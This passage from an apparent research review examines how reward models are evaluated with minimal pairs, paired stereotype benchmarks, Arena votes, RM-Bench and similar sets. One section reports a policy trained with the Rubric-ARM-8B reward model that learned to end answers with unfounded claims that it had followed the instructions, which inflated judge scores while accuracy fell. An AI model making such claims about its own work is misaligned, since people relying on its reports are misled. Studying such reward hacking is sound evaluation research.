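| Wrong genitive | hardly ever | 8.8% | 0.4% |
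| Missing *un-* | sometimes | 21.7% | 6.1% |
| Missing clause | sometimes | 28.7% | 13.7% |

One test sentence shows why the human-written pairs misleadingly suggest that this system would write *Ding* fairly often. The English is "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment", and the human translator chose *Gremium* for "committee" and *Personalie* for "appointment", where the system would have used the more common *Ausschuss* and *Ernennung*. The system gave the human translation a score of −3.61, and replacing *Personalie* with *Ding* raised this to −2.34. This counts as preferring the error, but the system was only picking the less unlikely of two sentences it would never have written. In the system's own wording, the correct sentence scored higher, at −0.09 compared with −1.25 for the one with *Ding*.

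Vamvas and Sennrich measure this mismatch as the average gap between the score of the system's own translation Ŷ and that of whichever test version it prefers:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\text{score}(\hat Y_i) - \max\bigl(\text{score}(Y_i^{\text{correct}}),\,\text{score}(Y_i^{\text{error}})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

For the small system, the gap was 2.5–2.8 on human-written pairs and 0.7–1.1 on machine-written ones. The paper concludes that minimal pairs predict a model's behaviour only when there is both good reason to suspect the error and test text that resembles what the model produces in use.

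The proposed remedy is to have four commercial systems translate the English sentences again and put the errors into those translations. These machine-written pairs still reveal real faults, since a stronger system scored at least 99.8% on seven of eight kinds of error but only 87.1% on missing clauses.

Some of the improvement may come from losing difficult sentences. Machine translations often avoid the construction that leads to the error, for example by writing "and" instead of a formal preposition meaning "along with". The researchers had to drop those sentences, and the genitive set shrank from 3,404 pairs to 635. They regard this as desirable, since a system that avoids a construction can't get it wrong. But testing the human-written versions of only the 635 remaining sentences would have shown how much the wording itself matters.

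### Do model-rewritten answers meet the two conditions?

Part of the problem doesn't apply to reward models. They score finished answers and don't write their own, so a forced choice tests the behaviour that matters. The problem returns when an evaluator uses the results to predict what a chatbot trained on those scores will write, which a forced choice doesn't test.

Vamvas and Sennrich suspect that false positives become more common when tests cover many hypotheses, including rare phenomena. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features that were already under suspicion, whereas RewardExplainer tests whatever reasons a language model proposes. RewardExplainer's addition and removal tests can't prevent false positives if the edited answers are all unlike the ones the reward model normally scores.

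Model-rewritten answers only partly meet the second condition. GPT-4o wrote the answers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, so they are machine-generated, but they also have to resemble the output of the chatbot in question. Few chatbots would mention "hemodynamic homeostasis" when asked about exercise, so a reward model's failure to penalise the phrase may have no effect on any chatbot.

A chatbot may still come to produce unusual text, because training pushes it towards whatever scores well, including text it would once hardly ever have produced. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend keeping human-written pairs for testing how robust a model is to unusual text. Strange edits are a reasonable way to find weaknesses in a reward model, but the evaluator should count how often the trained chatbot uses jargon before claiming that the weakness has spread to it.

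### Faults in paired stereotype benchmarks

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) audited four benchmarks that use paired sentences to detect social stereotypes in language models. They found that most of the pairs, unlike the German ones, were poorly made. The title refers to a test item labelled as being about race, which begins "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon".

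Four of the researchers drew up a list of faults and checked about 100 items from each of four benchmarks. In StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a model chooses between a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped one. In WinoBias and Winogender, it works out which person a pronoun refers to.

| Benchmark | Pairs without faults | Pairs with no faults beyond basic ones |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
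| StereoSet, follow-on sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Basic faults in CrowS-Pairs include spelling mistakes, paired sentences of very different lengths and edits that change two things at once. Correcting all of them would raise the dataset's usable share from 3% to only 7%.

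The other faults are harder to repair. An in-house editor counted each type in the same samples. In CrowS-Pairs, 33 of about 100 pairs did not contrast a stereotype with anything less stereotyped, and 30 were unnatural. Among StereoSet's single-sentence items, 39 compared things that don't belong together, such as a "black" and a "good" food. One CrowS-Pairs item reads "Vince was poor so he had very little money", and changing "poor" to "rich" makes it contradict itself. A model that prefers the first version may do so only because that version is consistent. Preference pairs can have the same fault, for instance if an edit makes an answer's opening sound certain but leaves "I'm not sure" at the end.

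Some pairs vary the wrong thing. StereoSet contrasts a caring mother with a mean one, but the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, so a test for it has to change the parent. Likewise, an evaluator who suspects that a reward model scores blunter advice higher when the user is a man would need to edit the user's description as well as the advice.

The audit also relies on human judgements, which vary. The editor recorded seven faults in Winogender's 120 items, so at least 94% had none by that count, whereas the researchers found no faults in 58%. The editor's tally leaves out a few types of fault, which may explain some of the difference. Blodgett and colleagues treat the editor's counts as lower bounds because people can miss faults.

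They also criticise the scoring. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs assume an unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time, but neither justifies that target or chooses pairs for which 50% would mean "unbiased". As with *Ding*, the scores also don't reflect whether the model would ever produce either sentence. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided an arbitrary target by measuring how often people chose each version.

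To fix these problems, Blodgett and colleagues suggest deciding what counts as a stereotype before writing any pairs, and involving experts and people who have experienced the harm. Pairs can also be checked during construction, as they were for *RuBLiMP* (2024), a set of Russian sentence pairs that each test one point of grammar. Annotators saw each pair next to the feature it was meant to isolate, and were told to reject the pair if it was implausible, missed the feature or changed more than one thing.

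### Indifferent or torn?

Faultless pairs can still get misleading labels. Someone who can't choose between two answers may see no difference that matters, or may see strong reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call these states indifference and conflict. They model a person as having several priorities, each of which may favour one of the answers. If s⁺ is the total weight of the reasons for the first answer and s⁻ the total for the second, then

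$$r = s^+ + s^-, \qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-$$

Here r measures how much is at stake, and κ measures how far the reasons favour one side. The person is indifferent if r is below a threshold τ_r, and in conflict if r is above τ_r but |κ| is less than τ_κ·r. Otherwise the person has a clear preference.

Suppose a user asks whether a short story is ready to send to a magazine, and it isn't. One answer is honest but blunt, and the other is kind but vague. For a reader who values both honesty and kindness, the weights s⁺ and s⁻ might be 0.40 and 0.36. Another pair differs only in using "but" or "however", with weights of 0.02 and 0.01. If τ_r is 0.1 and τ_κ is 0.2, the reader is torn over the first pair and indifferent to the second. A forced choice could easily produce a vote near 50–50 on both pairs, and a "tie" button would record both as ties.

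If people are indifferent between the two answers, the evaluator can drop the pair or make the edit stronger, but if they are torn, the edited feature matters a great deal and the evaluator needs to find out what people are weighing it against. Frequent conflict may also mean that the edit changed more than one thing, since a single change should seldom give people strong reasons on both sides, though a more confident tone can make an answer both clearer and less honest. Arena's "both are bad" button doesn't separate indifference from conflict, because people can be torn between two good answers or indifferent between two bad ones.

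People who must choose anyway may fall back on their most important priority, lean towards one side out of habit, or pick at random. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that this behaviour reduced the accuracy of the learned preferences a lot on some measures and modestly on others. Letting the simulated people report indecision substantially reduced the number of questions needed, even when a single tie option covered both states. But real people might press "torn" just to avoid thinking, which would reduce the benefit.

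Flanigan and Si identify a second problem that extra buttons can't solve, which is that some preferences concern a whole set of answers. Someone might want a chatbot's answers to two political questions to be balanced, with one leaning left and the other right. This person prefers a left-leaning answer to the first question if the second answer leans right, and a right-leaning answer if the second leans left. Without information about the other answer, the two possibilities cancel out, and the person appears indifferent on both questions despite caring strongly about balance. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of comparisons on single prompts can reveal the strongest preferences of this kind.

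### When a majority vote hides a divided public

A close vote can also come from people who are quite sure of their choice but disagree. *Diverging Preferences* found that this is common with AI answers.

Taking the majority removes the disagreement from the data. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter version of every answer and 40% prefer the longer one. The share of labels that favour the shorter version then depends on how many people vote on each pair:

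| Voters per pair | Majority labels favouring the shorter version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 25 | 85% |

Public opinion is the same in every row, but with enough voters, a reward model that always favours short answers would match every label and still disappoint two people in five. Majority voting also makes people look more one-sided in the edited-pair experiments. If opinion were the same on every pair and nobody chose a tie, the 20.9% of majorities that favoured more jargon would correspond to about 29% of individual votes.

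Three votes are too few to show which pairs are divisive. They split two to one 75% of the time when opinion is evenly divided, and 48% of the time when 80% of people agree. Telling these cases apart takes about 29 votes per pair. The evaluator can ask the same people again later to learn whether individuals are unsure or the public is divided. People who were indifferent or torn will often change their choices, unlike those with firm but opposing tastes. In the repeat test after three days, people made the same choice 68% of the time, so many of the original votes were probably not firm.

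### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Votes can also look more consistent than they are if early results determine which pairs people see next. Researchers in educational assessment found this with comparative judgement, in which examiners compare essays two at a time and a Bradley–Terry model turns their votes into a score for each essay. In the adaptive version, a program pairs essays whose scores so far are similar. Comparing closely matched essays gives more information about where they belong on a scale, whereas pairs with wide margins are better for finding out which of two models performs better.

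The usual measure of quality is scale separation reliability. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) gives it as

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{S^2(\hat\theta) - \text{MSE}}{S^2(\hat\theta)}$$

where S²(θ̂) is the variance of the estimated scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. A value of 0.9 should mean that 90% of the variation reflects real differences in quality.

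Suppose three essays, A, B and C, are equally good. By luck, A beats B in three votes out of four, and B beats C in three out of four. An adaptive program then ranks A first and C last, so it never pairs them. The model's estimated odds for A against C are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, and the estimated reliability is about 0.5, when the correct value is zero. If A and C had also met four times and won twice each, the estimated odds would have fallen to about 2 to 1, and the estimated reliability to zero. Lucky streaks also happen with random pairing, but random pairing tends to include the comparisons that correct them.

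*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which adaptive pairing gave reliabilities above 0.8 even on random data. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reports the same kind of distortion in real votes on 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. One panel of examiners compared the essays in adaptive pairs and another in random pairs, with about 14 judgements per essay in each panel. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.65 with adaptive pairs, 1.77 with random pairs, and 1.52 with all the data combined, including a smaller round-robin. An essay one standard deviation above average would beat an average essay 105 times for every loss if the standard deviation were 4.65, but fewer than five times if it were 1.52.

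The field's most common correction, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle, still left the adaptive figure at 3.76. Another correction adds a tiny fraction of a win in both directions between every two essays. This brought it down to 1.43, but the same setting shrank the scores from random pairs too much. Hamilton and Tawn therefore prefer a bootstrap method:

1. Estimate the scores from the real votes.
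2. Treat those scores as true and simulate the whole exercise many times, using the same pairing rule.
3. Measure how far the simulated estimates overshoot, and subtract that from the original scores.

In their simulations, this removed nearly all the bias. It requires knowing the exact pairing rule, which was not available for the real essays.

A simpler remedy is to make the pairing less adaptive. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes one that the software's developers and Bramley agreed on. The original program looked for pairs of essays with expected odds of about 2 to 1. The new version keeps paired essays at least 1.5 units apart on the model's scale, which corresponds to odds of at least about 4.5 to 1. The reliability figure should not be trusted until each essay has been through at least 15 rounds.

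Kimbell also reports a more direct check, in which two panels judged the same essays. Each panel had a reliability of 0.95, but their rankings correlated at only 0.64. If 95% of the variation in each panel's scores had reflected a quality that both panels recognised, the correlation should have been close to 0.95. Adaptive pairing may explain part of the gap, and the panels may also have valued different things. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* notes that disagreement between raters can also inflate the reliability coefficient.

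This problem is less of a risk for public leaderboards, where a model may receive thousands of votes, than for an evaluator who ranks many individual answers with a dozen votes each. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends about 41 comparisons per item, up from earlier advice of 12 to 37, although the right number depends on how many items there are and how much they differ. The betting test also lets past votes influence what people judge next, but it corrects for the choice of pairs, which the reliability coefficient does not.

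### A check for each fault

A placebo edit, a change that should make no difference, can catch some of these faults before anyone votes. It serves the same purpose as the *Ding* test. One example is rewriting film reviews to start with a vowel. If a reward model gives the edited version the higher score in far more or far fewer than 50 of 100 such pairs, the rewriting is probably affecting the scores.

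| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The edited text is unlike the chatbot's own | Compute the discrepancy for that chatbot, and count the feature in a few hundred of its ordinary answers |
| Rewriting creates an effect by itself | Run placebo edits; on 100 pairs, expect a preference rate of 40–60% |
| A pair changes the wrong thing or several things | Show people a random sample with the intended feature stated; if 100 pairs have no faults, the true rate is probably below 3% |
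| Ties mix indifference with conflict | Offer separate buttons for "no difference that matters" and "good reasons on both sides" |
| The majority hides divided opinion | Publish the vote counts, collect about 30 votes on a few pairs, and ask some voters again |
| People care about balance across answers | Have them compare whole sets of answers |
| Adaptive pairing inflates reliability | Feed coin-toss votes through the pairing rule, which should give a reliability near zero, and have a second panel judge random pairs |

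The last check can be done by splitting one panel's votes into two halves and correlating the scores, which is cheaper than recruiting a second panel. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, lists split-halves reliability as the other widely used measure. It works best when items are paired at random. If the pairing was adaptive, votes from both halves helped determine which items were paired, so the halves are not independent.

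## How contrastive sets compare with standard preference datasets

Even a contrastive set that passes all these checks supports narrower conclusions than a large collection of ordinary preference votes, but it can often support them at lower cost.

| | Standard dataset | Selected pairs | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Which answers people prefer on the sampled prompts | Which of two models people prefer where the two differ | How one feature affects people's choices |
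| Cost per usable conclusion | High for the first, low for later ones | Low, but new models need new votes | Low for features people care about, plus the cost of writing and checking |
| Coverage of real prompts | Good, if the prompts come from real use | Partial, though weights can correct for the selection | Usually poor, because the prompts have to suit the edit |
| Divided opinion | Visible only with several votes per pair | The same, and some selection rules avoid divisive prompts | Can show which feature divides people, given enough votes |
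| Ageing | Answers date, but prompts last longer | Dates once either model has a successor | Slow, until models stop showing the fault |

### What the standard datasets add

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from 2022, is an early standard preference dataset. Crowdworkers talked to the company's early models and chose the more helpful of two replies. In a separate part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Because the crowdworkers wrote their own provocations, the dataset includes attacks that someone writing minimal pairs might never think of. Its replies come from long-outdated models, but the prompts are still useful. In 2025, Mikhailov and colleagues took 25 of their 125 prompts from it and had newer models answer them.

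Arena votes cover a much wider range of requests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) turned 16,038 of them into a test set called PPE. The votes come from 6,120 people, compare 20 models and span more than 121 languages, although 55% of the prompts are in English. Such votes reflect how people weigh accuracy, tone, length and everything else together, including qualities that no evaluator thought to test. They can't show whether people disagree about a particular pair of answers, because each pair has only one vote.

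HelpSteer3 has at least three judgements per pair, so it gives some idea of how much people disagree about ordinary answers. It also includes the annotators' comments, which *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used to check whether reward models choose the right answer for the right reason. A contrastive set that records only votes lacks these comments, although the edit itself is evidence about the reason for a preference.

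The best results on the PPE votes barely improved between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, the best was 68.6%, from several LLM judges combined. When Lai and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 69.8%, while the more recent Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.7%. The likely obstacle is disagreement among voters, which limits how many individual votes any judge can match.

### What a conclusion costs

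Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators about $15 an hour. If a judgement takes three minutes, it costs 75 cents, and a set the size of PPE would cost about $12,000. (Arena's visitors vote for free, but few evaluators have a website with that many visitors.)

Suppose the evaluator wants to know which of two reward models agrees with people more often, and the two disagree on 20% of the pairs. Only those 3,208 pairs need votes, which would cost about $2,400 instead of $12,000. If 64% of the votes pick a winner, as on Arena, about 2,050 discordant items remain, enough to detect a 1.4-percentage-point gap in accuracy with 90% power.

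The amount of labelling saved shrinks as the number of reward models grows. With ten models, at least two will disagree on about 70% of the pairs, assuming each differs from the majority choice independently, so the evaluator still has to label most of the set.

Ordinary votes may not give the right answer to a question about one feature, however many are collected. In ordinary pairs, jargon tends to come with expertise, so more votes would only make a misleading figure more precise unless the analyst could separate the effects of jargon and expertise. At $0.75 per vote, the 300 votes on edited pairs that showed people's dislike of heavy jargon would cost $225.

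### How RM-Bench sets style against content

Most standard datasets can't show whether a reward model would choose a wrong answer because it looks better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this. In one example, a correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. A second answer wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and a third adds a clause to the wrong version. One reward model gave the three answers scores of 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the error barely lowered the score and the extra length raised it.

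GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For the chat questions, the researchers prompted it to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several attempts and kept one right and one wrong. For safety, they paired a suitable answer with an unnecessary refusal, or a suitable refusal with a harmful answer from an uncensored model. Only the chat part resembles a set of minimal pairs, since two attempts at a mathematics problem can differ from start to finish.

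Each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each style of one answer with each style of the other gives nine comparisons per pair, in three groups.

| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
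| Right answer formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The best reward model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. The 46.6% is this one model's result, although the abstract gives it as the average performance of state-of-the-art models. Nemotron-340B-Reward, which came third overall, scored 56.1% on the hard comparisons.

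A score near 50% usually suggests guessing, but a model that guessed would also get about 50% on the easy comparisons. The Skywork model was responding to both content and style. Suppose content adds c to the log-odds of choosing the right answer, and style adds s when it favours that answer and subtracts s when it doesn't. Then

$$c + s = \log\frac{0.890}{0.110} \approx 2.09, \qquad c - s = \log\frac{0.466}{0.534} \approx -0.14$$

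which gives c ≈ 0.98 and s ≈ 1.11. Style therefore counted slightly more than correctness. With equal styles, the model should be right about 73% of the time, close to the actual 74.7%.

The easy comparisons also reveal the opposite bias. SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, scored 69.4% on the hard comparisons but only 57.5% on the easy ones, which suggests that it favours plain answers. On the hard comparisons alone, it would have looked unusually resistant to style.

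Liu and colleagues also used RM-Bench to compare standard datasets as training material, testing reward models that had each learned from 60,000 comparisons in a different dataset. The model trained on HH-RLHF averaged 60.1%, and the one trained on Arena votes from 2023 averaged 52.2%. The lower score doesn't mean that the Arena votes were bad labels, because the correct answer always wins in RM-Bench, whereas an Arena visitor may not notice an error or may care more about a clear layout.

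In more recent results, reward models still got only about half of the hard comparisons right, even after DynaCF training. In October 2026, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reported results on the chat part for a range of mostly small, open reward models. The best, a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, scored 75.3%. The chat part has only 129 prompts, so such scores can have a margin of error of up to about 8 points.

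### Do the scores predict what a trained model does?

Developers want a reward model that leads to good answers, and they can use one in several ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. In PPO, a reinforcement learning method, the language model gradually learns, over many prompts, to write answers that score higher. In DPO, it learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, which a reward model can label. The language model being trained is called the policy.

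The table shows how well scores on various test sets have predicted the results. The 95% intervals are approximate and treat the reward models as independent, although many share a base model or training data.

| Test set | Outcome to predict | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Task scores after PPO | 4 | 0.55 | wider than −0.03 to 0.85 |
| PPE votes | Arena votes after DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
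| RewardBench 2 | Task scores with best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| HelpSteer3, in R-Align | Task scores after PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench 2, in R-Align | Task scores after PPO | 7 | 0.38 | −0.52 to 0.88 |
| PPE votes, in R-Align | Task scores after PPO | 7 | 0.22 | −0.64 to 0.83 |
| Personalized RewardBench | Fit to the user with best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 (ranks) | −0.70 to 0.88 |
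| Personalized RewardBench | Fit to the user after PPO | 6 | 0.37 (ranks) | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Only RewardBench 2 has enough reward models for a precise estimate, and that estimate applies to best-of-N sampling.

The RM-Bench correlation of 0.55 needs particular care. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07, which is about right for 12 points. These presumably come from four reward models tested in three areas (mathematics, code and safety). Results for the same reward model in different areas are not independent, so the true p-value is probably higher. With only four independent points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy to predict mathematics and safety but normal accuracy to predict code. They give a reason, but being able to choose the measure makes a correlation easier to find. They also found, again with four reward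 models, that those with higher hard accuracy on chat led to policies whose ratings depended less on style.

Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on the PPE votes predicts new human votes. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, put them on Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes. The reward models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings of the copies they trained. This is good evidence that accuracy on existing votes predicts new ones, but the test favoured PPE because the test labels, the final ratings and most of the training prompts came from Arena. The differences in rating were also small. The best copy finished 38 points above the original Llama model, and four of the nine finished slightly below it.

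They also object to test pairs with deliberately inserted errors, because these may not look like the errors models make on their own. Malik and colleagues found some support for this while building the factual part of RewardBench 2. Reward models had more trouble with wrong answers that language models produced naturally than with errors the language models were told to make. A high score on a set of edited errors may therefore overstate how well a reward model will do in training.

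### RM-Bench and Arena votes on the same reward models

Malik and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison between a contrastive set and a standard one. They trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO, and published each reward model's scores on both RM-Bench and the PPE votes. Their table gives these correlations:

| Outcome | Reward models included | RM-Bench | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|
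| After PPO | all 17 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| After PPO | 14, without the weakest three | −0.72 | −0.29 |
| With best-of-16 | 14, without the weakest three | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The high correlations in the first row depend on three deliberately bad reward models trained on reversed preferences. Either test set could identify these models. Without them, both correlations become negative.

The reason is that three of the 14 remaining reward models were built on Llama 8B Instruct, while the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which comes from a different line of training. These three had the highest RM-Bench scores but produced the three worst policies, with averages of 54.5 to 56.4, little better than the 54.1 the policy started with. Two other reward models, trained on a different mix of prompts, also produced weaker policies. The nine that matched the policy in both model lineage and prompts had RewardBench 2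 scores from about 50 to 69, but their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, which left little difference for a test set to predict.

Neither kind of set comes out ahead. PPE's small advantage in best-of-16 is well within the uncertainty for 14 reward models. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the top reward model's training recipe on their own base model rather than simply download that reward model.

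### R-Align and the right answer for the wrong reason

Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), RewardBench 2 and the PPE votes. But when each was used to train the same policy, the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B, even though RRM-32B kept giving it higher rewards.

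The models differed in their reasons. In one illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model picks the better answer, which is kind rather than cold, but picks it because it has a bulleted list. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare the models' reasons with a reference explanation, which for HelpSteer3 came from the annotators' comments. Among the HelpSteer3 pairs that RRM-32B judged correctly, 59.0% had reasons that didn't match, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

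Counting a reward model's choice as correct only if its reason also matched raised the correlations between accuracy and policy performance from 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 to 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96. But the paper's evidence that plain accuracy predicts little comes mostly from one reward model, RRM-32B. For the other six, the published scores give correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for plain accuracy, and the stricter measure still does better, at 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92.

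Two of the seven reward models had also been trained to give matching reasons, and they led to the best policies. This supports the training method, but it may make the measure look like a better predictor than it is for reward models not trained that way.

Minimal pairs could test the same suspicion without relying on a reward model's written explanation, which may leave out the real cause. If kindness decided the preference, removing the bullets from the kind answer should hardly change it. Annotators' comments are still useful because they may suggest bad reasons for a preference that the evaluator hadn't thought to test.

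### Pairs that fit one person

A reward model can also agree with most voters and still serve an individual badly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from real users. Each question comes with a list of things the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer in each pair to meet those wishes and the other to avoid them. Unlike a majority label, such a set allows for divided opinion, because the better answer depends on who asked.

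The set tests personal fit, but not in isolation, because the two answers also differ somewhat in general quality. The paper describes them as equal in quality, but its human ratings show a gap. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers that fitted the user averaged 4.89–4.97 for helpfulness in the three subject areas, and the others averaged 4.30–4.55. The others were also slightly less accurate and less relevant. The gap in personal fit was much larger, at about 4.9 against 1.5.

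The reward models' scores support the same conclusion. In the main test, the models were given the question and the answers but nothing about the user. If the pairs differed only in personal taste, the models should have scored about 50%, but the best reached 75.9%. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal wishes partly overlap with what most people want. Differences in the answers' general quality may also have raised the scores.

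The evidence on prediction is very weak because it rests on six reward models, and the better of the two rank correlations is 0.37. A random ordering of six items would give a correlation at least that far from zero about half the time. The researchers argue that their rankings are reliable because each accuracy score uses roughly a thousand pairs in each subject area. The pairs make each score precise, but six reward models are still too few to estimate a correlation. Two earlier personalised sets had correlations of 0.03 and 0.14 after PPO, which are too close to 0.37 to show which set predicts best.

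### When a better score gives a worse model

Liu and Wang describe a reward model that did well on tests but badly in training. Rubric-ARM-8B averaged 66.3% across their tests of preference accuracy, compared with 63.9% for the similar Rubric-RM-8B. They used each to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO. Qwen's average score over several benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 55.1 with the less accurate Rubric-RM-8B, but fell to 51.8 with Rubric-ARM-8B.

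The policy had learned to praise its own answers. Of its 541 answers on a test of following instructions, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these explicitly stated that the answer complied with the instructions. The original model produced 10 such endings, one of which stated compliance. The policy's strict accuracy on the same test fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, its score rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of that gain disappeared after a correction for style. With DPO, the same reward model gave slightly better results than the one it was compared with, so the result also depends on the training method.

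Accuracy on standard pairs did not reveal this, probably because few of the answers in them end with a claim to have followed the instructions. A minimal pair could have revealed it by adding a false claim of compliance to an answer that breaks an instruction. But someone would have had to think of testing for it, and the policy almost never made such claims before training. It therefore makes sense to inspect a policy during training, turn any new habit into edited pairs, and ask people to judge those pairs.

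A similar reversal occurred with RewardBench, an older benchmark. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, used two reward models to label training pairs for DPO. One scored 94.3 on RewardBench and the other 84.0, but the lower-scoring model's labels produced a policy that was 1.4 points better on average. The lower-scoring model was generative and the other was not, which may matter more than the difference in scores.

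### A trial at equal cost

None of these studies compared a contrastive set with a standard one using the same number of human labels. The comparison of RM-Bench with the PPE votes comes closest, but RM-Bench relies largely on automatic checks of correctness, while PPE has 16,038 human votes.

1. Recruit one pool of annotators, divide them randomly into three groups, and pay each group for the same number of hours. At three minutes a vote, 150 hours buys 3,000 votes.
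2. Have the first group judge ordinary answers to randomly chosen prompts. The second judges pairs on which the reward models disagree, drawn with known probabilities so that weights can correct for the selection. The third writes, checks and judges minimal pairs, all within its 150 hours.
3. Score the same reward models on all three sets. Build them on the same base model as the policy, so that a mismatch between the two can't decide the result.
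4. Use every reward model for best-of-16 sampling, and some of them for PPO.
5. Have new annotators compare the resulting answers on fresh prompts. Separately, count specific faults such as padding, agreement with false claims, and unfounded claims of compliance.

The trial would need about 131 reward models per set to tell a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.6 with 90% power, if each set had its own reward models. Testing the same reward models on every set should reduce that number, because the comparison is then paired. Best-of-16 sampling is practical at this scale, since the RewardBench 2 study used 113 reward models. PPO takes much more compute, and collecting the final votes would also be expensive. Frick and colleagues collected about 2,000 votes per model, which gave each rating a margin of error of about 10 points. At that rate, 30 policies would need about 30,000 votes, since each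 vote covers two policies. This is ten times the budget for each test set.

Ordinary votes will probably be better at predicting which policy people prefer overall, and minimal pairs at predicting how often a policy pads its answers or agrees with false claims. The researchers should specify both outcomes before the trial starts. Otherwise, they could make either kind of set look better by choosing the outcome afterwards.
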